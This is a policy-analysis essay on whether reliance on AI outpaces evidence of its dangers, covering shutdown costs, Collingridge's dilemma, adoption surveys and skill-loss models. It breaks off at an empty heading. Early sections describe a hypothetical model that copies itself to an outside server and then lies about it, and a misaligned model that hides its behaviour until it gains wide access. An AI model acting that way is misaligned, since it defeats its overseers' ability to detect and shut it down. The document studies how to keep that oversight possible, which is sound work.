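# Does Dependence on AI Grow Faster Than Evidence of Its Dangers?

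## What is being compared, and why does the order matter?

As firms, public services and armed forces come to rely on artificial intelligence (AI), switching off a dangerous AI system becomes more disruptive. The case for switching it off rests on evidence that it is dangerous, which doesn't necessarily build up at the same rate as reliance. A government that gets this evidence early can act with little disruption, but once reliance has grown, the same evidence may no longer justify a shutdown.

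Suppose a government's testers report that a widely used AI model, in a simulated exercise, copied itself to an outside server and then gave a false account of what it had done. The model may be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, or the testers may have designed the exercise badly. Banks use the model to screen payments for fraud, hospitals use it to read scans, and the army uses it to plan supply convoys. Ministers could legally withdraw it tomorrow, but they would have to justify frozen payments and cancelled operations with one ambiguous test. Three years earlier, when the same institutions used AI to draft letters, withdrawing it would have caused almost no disruption. But the AI of that time was not capable of copying itself to a server, so the testers would not have had this evidence to report.

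Their report is a *warning sign*: a test result, incident or harm that is more likely if AI is dangerous than if it is not. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine warning signs of different weights. If ministers start with odds of 1 to 99 that the model is dangerous, and then see a result five times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, they should move to odds of 5 to 99, or about 5%. Two more results of the same weight would take them past 50%, provided all three were independent. Three results from one flawed exercise are much weaker evidence. Evidence becomes *unambiguous* once most informed people, including former sceptics, accept that the danger is real.

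Reliance on AI can mean three things. *Adoption* is the share of firms, agencies or workers that use AI at all. *Integration* is how far their core operations run through it. *Dependence* is the loss an organisation or country would suffer if AI were gone, even after switching to the best available substitute. The number of users is a poor guide to dependence, because adoption can be high where dependence is low, and the reverse. A hospital where every doctor drafts letters with a chatbot has complete adoption but very little dependence, since without the chatbot the letters would merely take longer. A bank where a team of six uses a model to screen payments has hardly any adoption, but if it has dismissed the people who used to do the screening and no other model will do, it cannot safely open without that model.

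We can't directly compare how fast dependence on AI and evidence of its dangers grow, because dependence is measured in the money, delays and sometimes lives a shutdown would cost, and evidence is measured in probabilities. We can relate them through the *political threshold*, the largest cost a government will impose on its own country to stop a danger, given the evidence it has. Suppose a government would give up 1% of national income to stop a danger it considers as likely as not, and 5% to stop one it considers certain. At even odds, it will accept a shutdown that costs 0.5%. If the cost has reached 2% by the time the odds are even, the government will wait for stronger evidence, and the cost may keep rising while it waits.

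Let C(t) be the cost at time t of a particular shutdown, E(t) the evidence so far, and T(E) the political threshold at that level of evidence. The *window* is the period in which C(t) ≤ T(E(t)) and a shutdown is still possible. It may never open. It may also close and reopen, because a good substitute lowers C and a disaster can suddenly raise T.

The *point of no return* is the time after which people could no longer shut the AI down even if they chose to. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, uses the phrase for something similar, the moment when governments lose the ability to restrain AI development, and warns that they may not recognise it when it comes. He lists fifteen ways of losing that ability and grades each by how hard it would be to undo. He grades societal dependence as difficult to undo and five others as "almost impossible", including continued progress in training methods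 and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. On his account, dependence mainly makes restraint harder, while other developments are more likely to make it permanently impossible.

### The four scopes of a shutdown

A *shutdown* here means withdrawing AI from use, and the disruption it causes depends heavily on how much AI is withdrawn. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

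| What leaves service | Best remaining substitute | Main sources of cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model | The same company's previous model, or a rival's | Retesting, and adjusting the software around it |
| One company's models | Rival companies' models | New contracts, rewritten software, a possible shortage of computing capacity at the rivals |
| All frontier models | Older and smaller models | Every task that only the best models do well enough |
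| All AI | People and conventional software | Rehiring and retraining, and work for which too few skilled people remain |

A wide shutdown can do more harm than the sum of the harms from narrow ones. If two models do a job equally well, removing one does little harm because the other can still do the job, but removing both loses the job's full value. So the easy withdrawal of one model is weak evidence about how harmful it would be to withdraw them all.

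How many models a government needs to withdraw depends on what caused the warning sign. A fault peculiar to one model justifies withdrawing that model. If the fault comes from a training method that every leading company uses, moving banks and hospitals to a rival's model replaces one dangerous model with another, and only withdrawing all frontier models would help. The wider shutdown would cause more disruption. It also needs more evidence, because the case for it must cover models in which testers have not yet found the fault.

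A ban on training new models is a different measure, and disrupts present users much less. In the regime that Barnett analyses, governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing but let everyone keep running existing models, on the assumption that none of these is catastrophically dangerous. He treats powering down the chips altogether as a last resort if rival states cannot trust any subtler form of monitoring, and notes that it would sacrifice the economic benefits of existing models. Once a dangerous model exists, however, a training ban comes too late. By his figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, and anyone can copy them and no inspector can prove that they have been deleted. A company that shuts down its own hosted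 service still cannot recall the copies of a model that others have downloaded.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge set out the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them or see them coming, and must still be able to change the technology. Early in its life, they can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have redirected its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or what exhaust would do to city air. By 1980 the harms were plain, but roads, suburbs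 and whole industries depended on the car. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment. Other technologies adjust to the first, so changing it means changing many others too.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. In his view, a new technology's effects could not be predicted, so he concentrated on keeping control cheap rather than on improving forecasts. As Croy (1996) reports in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, he considered a decision correctable if people could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if its costs were small and soon put right. In practice, Genus and Stirling explain, this means keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing low fixed costs wherever the cost of a remedy is unknown. Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive, since it gives up economies of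 scale. He associated inflexible technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. The data centres behind frontier models have at least the last three. Their customers may have more flexibility if a rival's model can do the same work.

Croy objects that the remedy depends on prediction, which Collingridge rules out. Correctability costs money, and a developer deciding how much to spend on it needs some idea of how likely and how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. Croy's own answer is that knowledge comes by degrees, and for most technologies it falls somewhere between ignorance and hindsight. An electric car in 1990, for example, was new, yet its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars.

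The main criticism of the dilemma itself comes from the historical record. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of managing environmental and safety hazards, accepts that there is a trade-off between knowledge and control but rejects the conclusion that societies always act too late. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways, through smoke or toxic waste, so regulators know what to look for before they understand the invention. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case of his dilemma, has caused far fewer deaths than people feared in the 1970s. The article puts the toll of the Chernobyl accident at about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected cancer deaths, against an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. It credits nuclear power's record to layers of redundant safeguards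 and a small number of sites run by competent operators. Frontier AI has something like the second advantage, since most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but it is unclear whether anyone yet knows how to build the safeguards.

### Two expectations about AI

The government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's. AI improves quickly and evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. The report stresses the harm that may occur during the wait, whereas Collingridge stresses the growing difficulty of control, and a government that waits could face both problems.

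*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company, makes the starkest case that dependence on AI will grow faster than evidence of its dangers. It argues that firms that decline to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind firms that do. AI first writes emails, then runs projects and departments, then manages supply chains too complicated for any person to follow, and only more AI can keep up with the pace. The paper calls this self-reinforcing dependence. "Irreversible entanglement" follows when essential infrastructure and markets can no longer do without AI and people have lost the skills to take over. The paper compares AI to the power grid, which a country could switch off only by doing itself immense harm. Armies are in the same position, because a force without AI would be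 outmatched by one that has it. On this account, nobody ever decides to hand over control, but people take a series of steps that each save time or money and look sensible at the time.

The passage describes a mechanism but gives no rates, so it cannot show that dependence will arrive before the evidence does. It also fails to distinguish between two kinds of loss from giving up AI. Some of the loss is relative, because a firm or an army suffers when its rivals keep their AI. This loss would shrink if all the rivals gave up AI at once and could check on one another, which is why Barnett thinks that lasting restraint requires international verification. The loss of skills is absolute, because a treaty would not bring back the people who knew how to run the supply chain.

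Sienicki and Sienicki made a more cautious version of the argument in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026. They argue that an off switch works only if people can spot the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop those components without causing something worse. Dependence makes the last condition harder to meet. A hospital or a bank may have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but keep it running because it has no workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore judge control by whether an organisation could take the work back in practice, whatever its formal rights. They do not regard the outcome as inevitable, because independent fallback systems, staff who retain their expertise and rehearsed procedures for switching over would all reduce the harm from an interruption.

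*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues that AI is already so widely deployed that there is no practical way back. It contrasts AI with stem cell research, which moved slowly enough for the ethical debate to come first. But wide deployment shows adoption and is only weak evidence of dependence. The claim that there is no way back is much stronger for models that anyone can download than for those that run only on their makers' computers.

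People who see AI as a "normal technology" expect the opposite order. They think organisations take up new tools slowly, because they have to rebuild procedures, retrain staff and satisfy insurers and regulators. Organisations try AI first where mistakes do little harm, and those mistakes come to light while the old staff and software are still there, so each one serves as a warning before much damage is done. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lends this some support. Regulation usually lags, as it did with millions of polluting cars, but as an activity grows, its harms become harder to deny, engineers show that remedies are feasible, and advocates of control who lost early on begin to win.

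The same article counts catching up late as success only where the damage builds gradually, people can undo it, and there is no sudden collapse. It also lists the kinds of risk that societies have managed badly, including those that work through newly discovered mechanisms and those that come from diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. Misaligned AI could well fit both descriptions. Much therefore depends on whether early mistakes reveal the more serious dangers. A chatbot that invents court cases embarrasses a lawyer within weeks, but a misaligned model that behaved well until it had wide access to banks and armies would give no such early warning. Years of careful, gradual adoption might therefore expose only the first kind of problem.

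## How fast and how deeply are firms and governments adopting AI?

About a quarter of American firms now use AI, up from roughly a sixth a year ago, but few have built it into their core operations. The evidence on how many firms use AI is fairly reliable, but there is much less on how deeply they use it, which matters more to how much harm a shutdown would do.

### Counting the firms

The best source on the share of American firms that use AI is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, according to a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The Bureau divides 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and surveys one group every two weeks. About 20,000 firms replied each time in late 2025. The Bureau first asked about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% of firms said they had used it in the previous two weeks. That share had risen to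 about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

On 17 November 2025 the Bureau then stopped asking whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", as Willison (2026) documents in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. A bakery whose owner wrote job adverts with a chatbot should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Measured adoption jumped to about 18%. Allen calculates that it rose by 159% among manufacturers, compared with 47% among professional services firms, presumably because manufacturers use AI more in the office than on the production line.

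A government shutdown had also halted the survey from 1 October to 13 November, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, so nobody can tell exactly how much adoption grew across the break. Most of the jump must come from the change in wording, since the old series had been rising by only about a third of a percentage point a month. Comparing 3.7% in 2023 directly with 25% today would therefore badly overstate the growth.

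On the broader question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* puts the share of firms using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Use has grown faster since. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 20.6% of firms using AI in mid-June, 22.4% in early August, 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October and, most recently, 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November. When surveyed from December to May, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, slightly below the share that did.

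The last two readings come with another change of wording. In September 2026 a presidential order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and the Bureau added the new name to its question, with a reminder of the old one. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first round afterwards, the share of firms that did not know whether they used AI rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. The new name may have confused people, though nobody has established the cause. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so AI use probably did not decline.

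Large firms use AI most. By Willison's averages, about 30% of firms with at least 250 employees used it in February 2026 and 40.7% by early October, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees. Use also varies by industry. In May, 39.7% of information firms and 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, but only about 14% of retailers did, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The national average therefore understates use in finance and insurance, where suddenly withdrawing AI could do wide harm because many other businesses rely on banks and insurers every day.

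### Why other surveys give 40% to 80%

In November 2025, when the Census figure was about 18%, a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put adoption at 78%. Part of the difference comes from how the surveys weight firms. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. The Atlanta Fed weights each firm by its number of employees, so its 78% is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI somewhere. If nine firms have two employees each and don't use AI, and a tenth has 82 employees and does, adoption is 10% when every firm counts equally and 82% when every employee does. In the real economy, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workforce.

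Allen attributes a considerable share of the gap to this difference in who is sampled and how. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the Bureau's survey by employment and gets 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys. Differences in who answers and in what they count as using AI probably account for much of the rest.

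*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), reports a larger survey that includes the Atlanta survey as its American part. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their firms used AI. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* gives national figures from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives know best what their firms do. In the Census survey, about one respondent in ten says they do not know whether the firm uses AI. The American and British teams recruited executives by telephone to confirm their positions and did not pay them, because paid online surveys of executives can attract large numbers of impostors.

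However, Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report using AI because investors and boards now see it as a sign of efficiency. The Census Bureau originally designed its question to pick up substantial use, so firms that have answered it for years may still leave out occasional chatbot queries.

Other surveys go to workers, some of whom use AI without telling their employers. Allen reports that about 41% of the American workforce used generative AI for work in November 2025, according to the Real-Time Population Survey. The payments company Ramp instead checks which of its more than 85,000 business customers paid for AI in a given month. This method misses free tools, and Ramp's customers may not resemble firms in general. The highest estimate comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026*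 that 36% of them work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

| Survey | Who or what it measures | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Allen | Firms, each counted equally | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 18%, December 2025 |
| Census Bureau, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Firms, weighted by employment | The same | 32%, November 2025 to January 2026 |
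| Real-Time Population Survey, in Allen | Individual workers | Any use of generative AI for work | 41%, November 2025 |
| Ramp | Payment records of its customers | A payment for AI that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Atlanta survey, in Allen | Executives' firms, weighted by employment | Any use of AI by the firm | 78%, November 2025 |
| McKinsey, in Benaich | Respondents worldwide, many at very large companies | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90%, May to June 2026 |

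Figures weighted by employment are more useful than a plain count of firms for estimating the harm from an AI shutdown, because losing AI at one large bank would matter more than losing it at a hundred cafés. But even the 78% figure includes firms where AI has almost no effect. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported that it had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firms over three years. A firm that has kept its staff and produces no more per worker with AI than it did before would probably lose little by giving it up.

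That inference holds for the typical firm at the start of 2026. It does not cover the one in ten firms that did see an effect, and the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In October 2026 the researchers published a revised version covering nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, reports that 78% of firms in the revised version use AI, but that executives still credit AI with only 0.2% a year of extra productivity growth and almost no change in employment. The researchers added countries, so the rise from 69% to 78% does not measure growth in adoption.

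Europe's official figures are lower. About 15% of people in the European Union used AI at work in 2025, and 8.4% did in Bulgaria, according to data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, cited by 24 часа. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that adoption among European firms rose on average between 2021 and 2025, with small firms behind large ones in every country studied. Across the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the gap in adoption between firms with at least 250 employees and those with fewer than 50 widened from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025, according to the OECD's December 2026 outlook, as reported in Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026).

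### The flat patch of late 2025

Adoption has not grown smoothly. In November 2025 Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* gathered several signs of a stall. The employment-weighted Census measure had fallen one percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at the largest businesses. Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that 37% of Americans used generative AI at work in September, down from 46% in June. In another survey, Alex Bick and colleagues found that 12.1% of working-age adults used it at work every day in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that 45% of firms were paying for AI in November, the same as in October.

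Some of this was probably noise. If Hartley's numbers are right, a fifth of the people using AI at work gave it up in one summer, which is hard to believe. According to Allen, the survey run by Bick and colleagues recorded its strongest quarterly growth in work use in the three months to November 2025, just as work use was stalling in the other surveys.

Growth then resumed. The Census share was 17.5% in early February 2026, hardly different from November, but by early October it had risen by seven percentage points. Ramp's share reached 55.9% in September, 12.1 points higher than a year before. The AI company Anthropic led much of the growth. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that the number of businesses paying for Anthropic's products began to grow much faster early in the year, and that more businesses came to pay for them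 than for those of any other provider Ramp tracks.

Ramp attributed the stall to the fading effect of a large improvement in the models, which had led to a burst of adoption in early 2025. On this account, another burst would require another such improvement, for example in what the models could do. The recovery fits this explanation, though a single stall and recovery cannot establish it. If it is right, faster AI progress would bring faster adoption. A government that extrapolated from the flat months of 2025 would have overestimated how much time it had.

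### How deep the use goes

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports on a Census Bureau survey, covering November 2025 to January 2026, that asked firms about their use of AI in 15 business functions, including finance, human resources and customer service. It found that 18% of firms used AI. Of those, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often in sales and marketing, strategy or IT, so only about 8% of all firms used it in four or more. Two-thirds of users relied on it only to assist people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it.

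Counting the business functions in which a firm uses AI is an imperfect way to measure integration. A bank that screens every payment with a model would report one function, while a consultancy that uses AI to draft memos in six departments would report six. Still, firms that used AI in more functions, and invested more in adapting their operations to it, were more likely to have cut jobs. The paper finds only a correlation, but if broad use leads to job cuts, some firms are losing the staff they could fall back on as their use of AI spreads.

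In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for American small-business owners. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% (18% of the users) had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most, and the Census Bureau finds that fewer than a quarter of firms with under 50 employees use AI, so the 86% does not represent small firms in general. The low rate of full integration is more informative because it appears even in such a keen group.

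Even daily use of AI can be shallow. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 63% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs sample used it every day, but 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. Only 18% used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The kinds of work they use AI for are changing quickly. The share of users who used AI for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share who used it to write marketing copy fell.

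The gap between adoption and integration also appears in poorer countries. The World Bank's International Finance Corporation (IFC) surveyed 1,666 firms in emerging markets and found that 71% used AI. Market Business News' *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI* reports that 57% of those using it internally were experimenting or using it in a limited way, while 10% had embedded it across core processes. All the firms had venture capital or private equity backing, so they probably had more money and technical skill than other local firms.

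Surveys of individuals show the same pattern. In most OECD and G20 countries, 60% to 75% of adults use generative AI occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it for work every day, according to OECD figures reported by Nairametrics. In the United States, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use generative AI, but in most occupations and for most tasks, fewer than half do. Workers who don't use it may matter a good deal if AI systems are shut down, because they still do the same work without AI and could presumably show their colleagues how.

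A small group of firms spends far more on AI than the rest. Among firms that pay for AI, Ramp's records for September 2026 show median spending of $15.70 per employee overall and $9,567 per employee in the top 1%. At the higher rate, a firm would spend about $115,000 per employee each year, as much as another salary. Some of these firms probably sell products built on AI models and would have to close if they lost access to them. The harm to the rest of the economy would depend on who their customers are, which spending records don't include.

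In its 2026 survey of small businesses, the US Chamber of Commerce came closer to asking about dependence than the other surveys did. Of the businesses that use AI, 78% said that limiting their access would slow their growth and 75% that it would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby, and the same report includes a warning about the cost of complying with differing state AI laws, so it has an interest in showing that restrictions would hurt. The question is also vague, because "limiting access" could mean losing one chatbot or all of them, and an owner who could easily switch to another company's model might still answer yes. But fear of losses can influence politicians even if the losses would be small, since owners who believe a shutdown would reduce their profits have reason to oppose it, and the Chamber can lobby Congress for them.

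### Governments

FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* reports how several American officials described their agencies' use of AI at a conference in Washington in October 2026. Staff at the National Institutes of Health were using AI for personal productivity a year earlier and have since turned to purpose-built applications. This is the same move from adoption to integration that the business surveys are meant to measure. The Library of Congress receives more proposals for AI experiments than it can support. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, uses only specific models so that it can trust their output.

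A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week on average, or 5% of a 40-hour week. The department would lose roughly that much staff time if it gave the chatbot up. That loss would be noticeable across a large organisation, but the department could absorb it.

Officials often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks or approves what an AI system does. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called this "untenable" in government after cuts to staff and contractors, saying "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wants AI agents to do the work and then report back. He would let them run without a person only with minimal privileges, on networks that the department had analysed and monitored continuously, and he also called for regulation of AI. An adviser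 at Customs and Border Protection disagreed and wanted to keep people in the loop.

Rojas was giving one official's opinion, and partly describing what he would like to build, but his reasoning matters more than his rank. At the Department of Agriculture the staff cuts came first, whereas people who expect gradual adoption assume that an organisation will keep its existing staff while it tries AI. For many office tasks the best substitute for AI is a person, so a budget cut can make an agency more dependent on AI even if it uses no more AI than before. It also leaves fewer people to notice when the AI goes wrong. Kevin Walsh, who leads an IT and cybersecurity team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, told the same conference that the government lacks the oversight and expertise to understand what its AI is doing.

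These accounts include no growth rate for government as a whole. They suggest that agencies may integrate AI for a reason largely unrelated to its quality. If so, surveys of private firms would be a poor guide to adoption by agencies.

### Growth rates

Estimates of AI adoption differ in level but show fairly similar growth. To smooth the Census results, the table compares the average of the first six surveys after the question changed in November 2025 with the average of the last six before it changed again. All changes are per year.

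| Measure of adoption | Earlier | Later | Points a year | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI, from Kent Applied | 17.9%, winter 2025–26 | 23.3%, summer 2026 | 8 | 47% |
| Firms paying for AI, from Ramp | 43.8%, September 2025 | 55.9%, September 2026 | 12 | 28% |
| US workers using generative AI for work, from Allen | 31%, November 2024 | 41%, November 2025 | 10 | 31% |
| US small businesses using AI, from Texas Border Business | 58%, 2025 | 66%, 2026 | 8 | 14% |
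| Goldman Sachs graduates using AI, from The Tribune | 77%, 2025 | 86%, 2026 | 9 | 12% |

Adoption is rising by about 8 to 12 percentage points a year across the groups surveyed. Points are a better unit than percentage growth here, because adoption that starts at 77% cannot grow by half. The older Census question showed a rise of only 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, but it left out much office work. Growth in points must slow as adoption approaches 100%, but the Census figure is still far below that, even for firms with at least 250 employees.

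Integration is much harder to measure. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) collects McKinsey's figures, which are the longest list of repeated measures. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%, and the share using it in three or more functions rose from 51% to 56%. These are gains of five or six percentage points in a year, or relative increases of 10% to 16%. Agents are spreading faster at the largest companies, where the share scaling them rose from 27% to 40%, a relative increase of nearly half. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

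An earlier Goldman Sachs survey, reported in *Ninety-three percent report positive business impact*, put full integration at 14%. The latest figure is almost the same, at 15% of all respondents. But if the 14% covered only AI users, it should be compared with the latest figure for AI users, 18%, which is a substantial rise. Allen's figures show daily use of generative AI at work rising by 32% in the year to November 2025, while figures in Mint show a rise of only 4% in the year to August 2025, although both come from the same survey project.

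OpenAI has reported the fastest growth. Weekly use of its agents by small and medium-sized firms in the European Union increased more than eightfold between early May and early October 2026, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026). OpenAI sells these agents and launched a new product for them in July, so the starting point was probably very low. A firm can also use an agent without handing over anything it could not take back.

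A reasonable estimate is that integration is growing by 10% to 50% a year, which would double it in about seven years at the low end and less than two at the high end. But the evidence is weak. Respondents decide for themselves what "scaling" or "fully integrated" means, and their definitions may change as the tools improve. The samples of large companies, Goldman Sachs graduates and OpenAI's customers are unrepresentative. Most of the measures have been taken only twice, and the Census count of business functions, which has the best sample, only once.

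## What makes reliance on AI hard to reverse?

Growing reliance on AI would matter less if organisations could drop AI as easily as they adopted it. A change shows *hysteresis* when it persists after its cause has gone. For example, an office might adopt AI while it is cheap and keep using it after the price rises, because its staff have forgotten how to do the work themselves.

Factors other than skill loss may also make reliance on AI hard to reverse. A firm may fear falling behind rivals that keep using AI, or may have rebuilt its software around one model. Investors have also lent large sums on the expectation that AI will keep growing.

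### Skills that fade without practice

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population of workers who can do a task with or without AI. Workers earn b with AI, regardless of skill, and s without it, where s is their skill level, from 0 to 1. People who work without AI gain skill at a rate of λH × (1 − s), so they learn more slowly as they near full expertise. People who use AI lose skill at a rate of λA × s.

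From time to time, each worker looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If one of them uses AI and the other does not, the worker switches to the colleague's way of working with probability ½ + (β/2) × (the colleague's earnings − the worker's own). Workers do not think ahead, so someone who drops AI to copy a skilled colleague may have already lost their own skill.

| Parameter | Meaning | Usual value |
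|---|---|---|
| b | Earnings from work with AI, where an expert without AI earns 1 | Between 0.1 and 1.2 |
| λH | Speed at which people relearn by working without AI | 0.2 |
| λA | Speed at which the skills of AI users fade | 0.2 |
| β | How strongly earnings influence copying | 0.8 |
| μ | Share of decisions that are random, for example out of curiosity | 0 or 0.02 |
| c | Loss of value in AI work as more people produce similar output | 0 |

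One unit of time is the average gap between a worker's decisions about whether to use AI. At a rate of 0.2, skills take about five units to adjust.

In a population of experts, AI spreads only if b is above 1, because an expert already earns 1 without it. If AI spreads, everyone loses their skills, and b then falls to 0.9, an expert would earn more without AI, but there are no experts left. A worker who gives up AI earns almost nothing at first and will probably go back to it before relearning much, and anyone who copies that worker also starts from nothing. Lambiotte shows that independent work spreads again only if the people who give up AI have an average skill above b while they work without it. With the values in the table, this requires b to fall below 0.32. When b is between 0.32 and 1, a population keeps working the way it already does, with or without AI. If skills never faded, the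 switch to AI and the switch back would both happen at b = 1.

How far b must fall depends on how quickly people relearn skills. If they relearn twice as fast, the lower threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, which is why Lambiotte expects retraining to make a return easier. How quickly skills fade changes neither threshold, but it affects how easily a population tips into reliance. At b = 0.6, the tipping point is about 71% adoption when skills fade slowly (λA = 0.1) and 48% when they fade quickly (λA = 0.4). Tools that keep their users thinking would therefore slow the shift to reliance without making it easier to reverse.

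Reversing reliance on AI also depends on who has the remaining skill. In simulations that all began with 70% adoption and the same average skill, some populations returned to independent work and others moved to full AI use. A unit of skill counted about three times as much in a non-user as in an AI user, because an AI user's skill keeps fading. Surveys of adoption therefore cannot show whether a workforce could go back.

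When b changes faster, the gap widens between the value at which people adopt AI and the value at which they give it up. Lambiotte made 2% of decisions random, raised b steadily from 0.1 to 1.2, held it there and then lowered it. When b changed very slowly, adoption rose above one half at b = 0.86 and fell back below one half at b = 0.45. At about 33 times that speed, the figures were 1.11 and 0.19. If workers reconsider their use of AI once a week, the faster rise takes about two years. Habits lag behind the technology in both directions, so people adopt AI late and keep using it long after it has stopped being worthwhile.

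In a further experiment, Lambiotte found a threshold of about four months. He started with few AI users and b at 0.6, raised b to 1.2 for a limited time, as a period of very low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. After a 15-week boost, every simulated population went back to low AI use. After 16 weeks, 30% of them stayed with AI, and after 17 weeks all of them did. The threshold is how long the temporary advantage had to last for a population to keep relying on AI once it ended, not the point at which a person loses a skill for good or a shutdown becomes impossible.

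The 16 weeks are not a forecast, since Lambiotte did not fit the model to any data. The figure is based on people reconsidering once a week. If they reconsidered once a month, the same calculation would give about 16 months. If skills faded at a quarter of the usual speed, it would give 37 weeks instead of 16.

A shutdown would also leave these workers no choice but to practise. Under the model's learning equation, a person who has lost all their skill regains half of it in three and a half weeks and 90% in under twelve. These times, like the four months, are only illustrative, and a radiologist would surely need longer. But in this model, people who lose their skill become unwilling to give up AI and can still relearn, so the harm from a shutdown is the work they do badly in the meantime.

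In *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, Battu (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result by assuming that people need some remaining expertise around them to relearn. Battu models the capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, z, which also runs from 0 to 1. It grows at a rate of η × e × z^γ × (1 − z), where e is how much people explore for themselves, and decays at a rate of ρ × (1 − e) × z. Because γ is greater than 1, growth weakens faster than decay as z falls. Below a certain level, capacity keeps shrinking even after AI is gone, and only apprenticeships, protected practice or deliberate retraining can restore it.

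With Battu's illustrative numbers, capacity is caught in this trap only if it falls below about 5% of its maximum. Above that level, it recovers unaided once AI is removed. Capacity would eventually fall that low if AI use stayed above 58% of its highest possible intensity. The model gives the opposite result if AI leads people to explore more, for instance by suggesting rival hypotheses that they then have to test. Neither Battu nor Lambiotte calibrated their model, so the two papers show how skill loss could trap a workforce but not whether it will.

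### Measured skill loss

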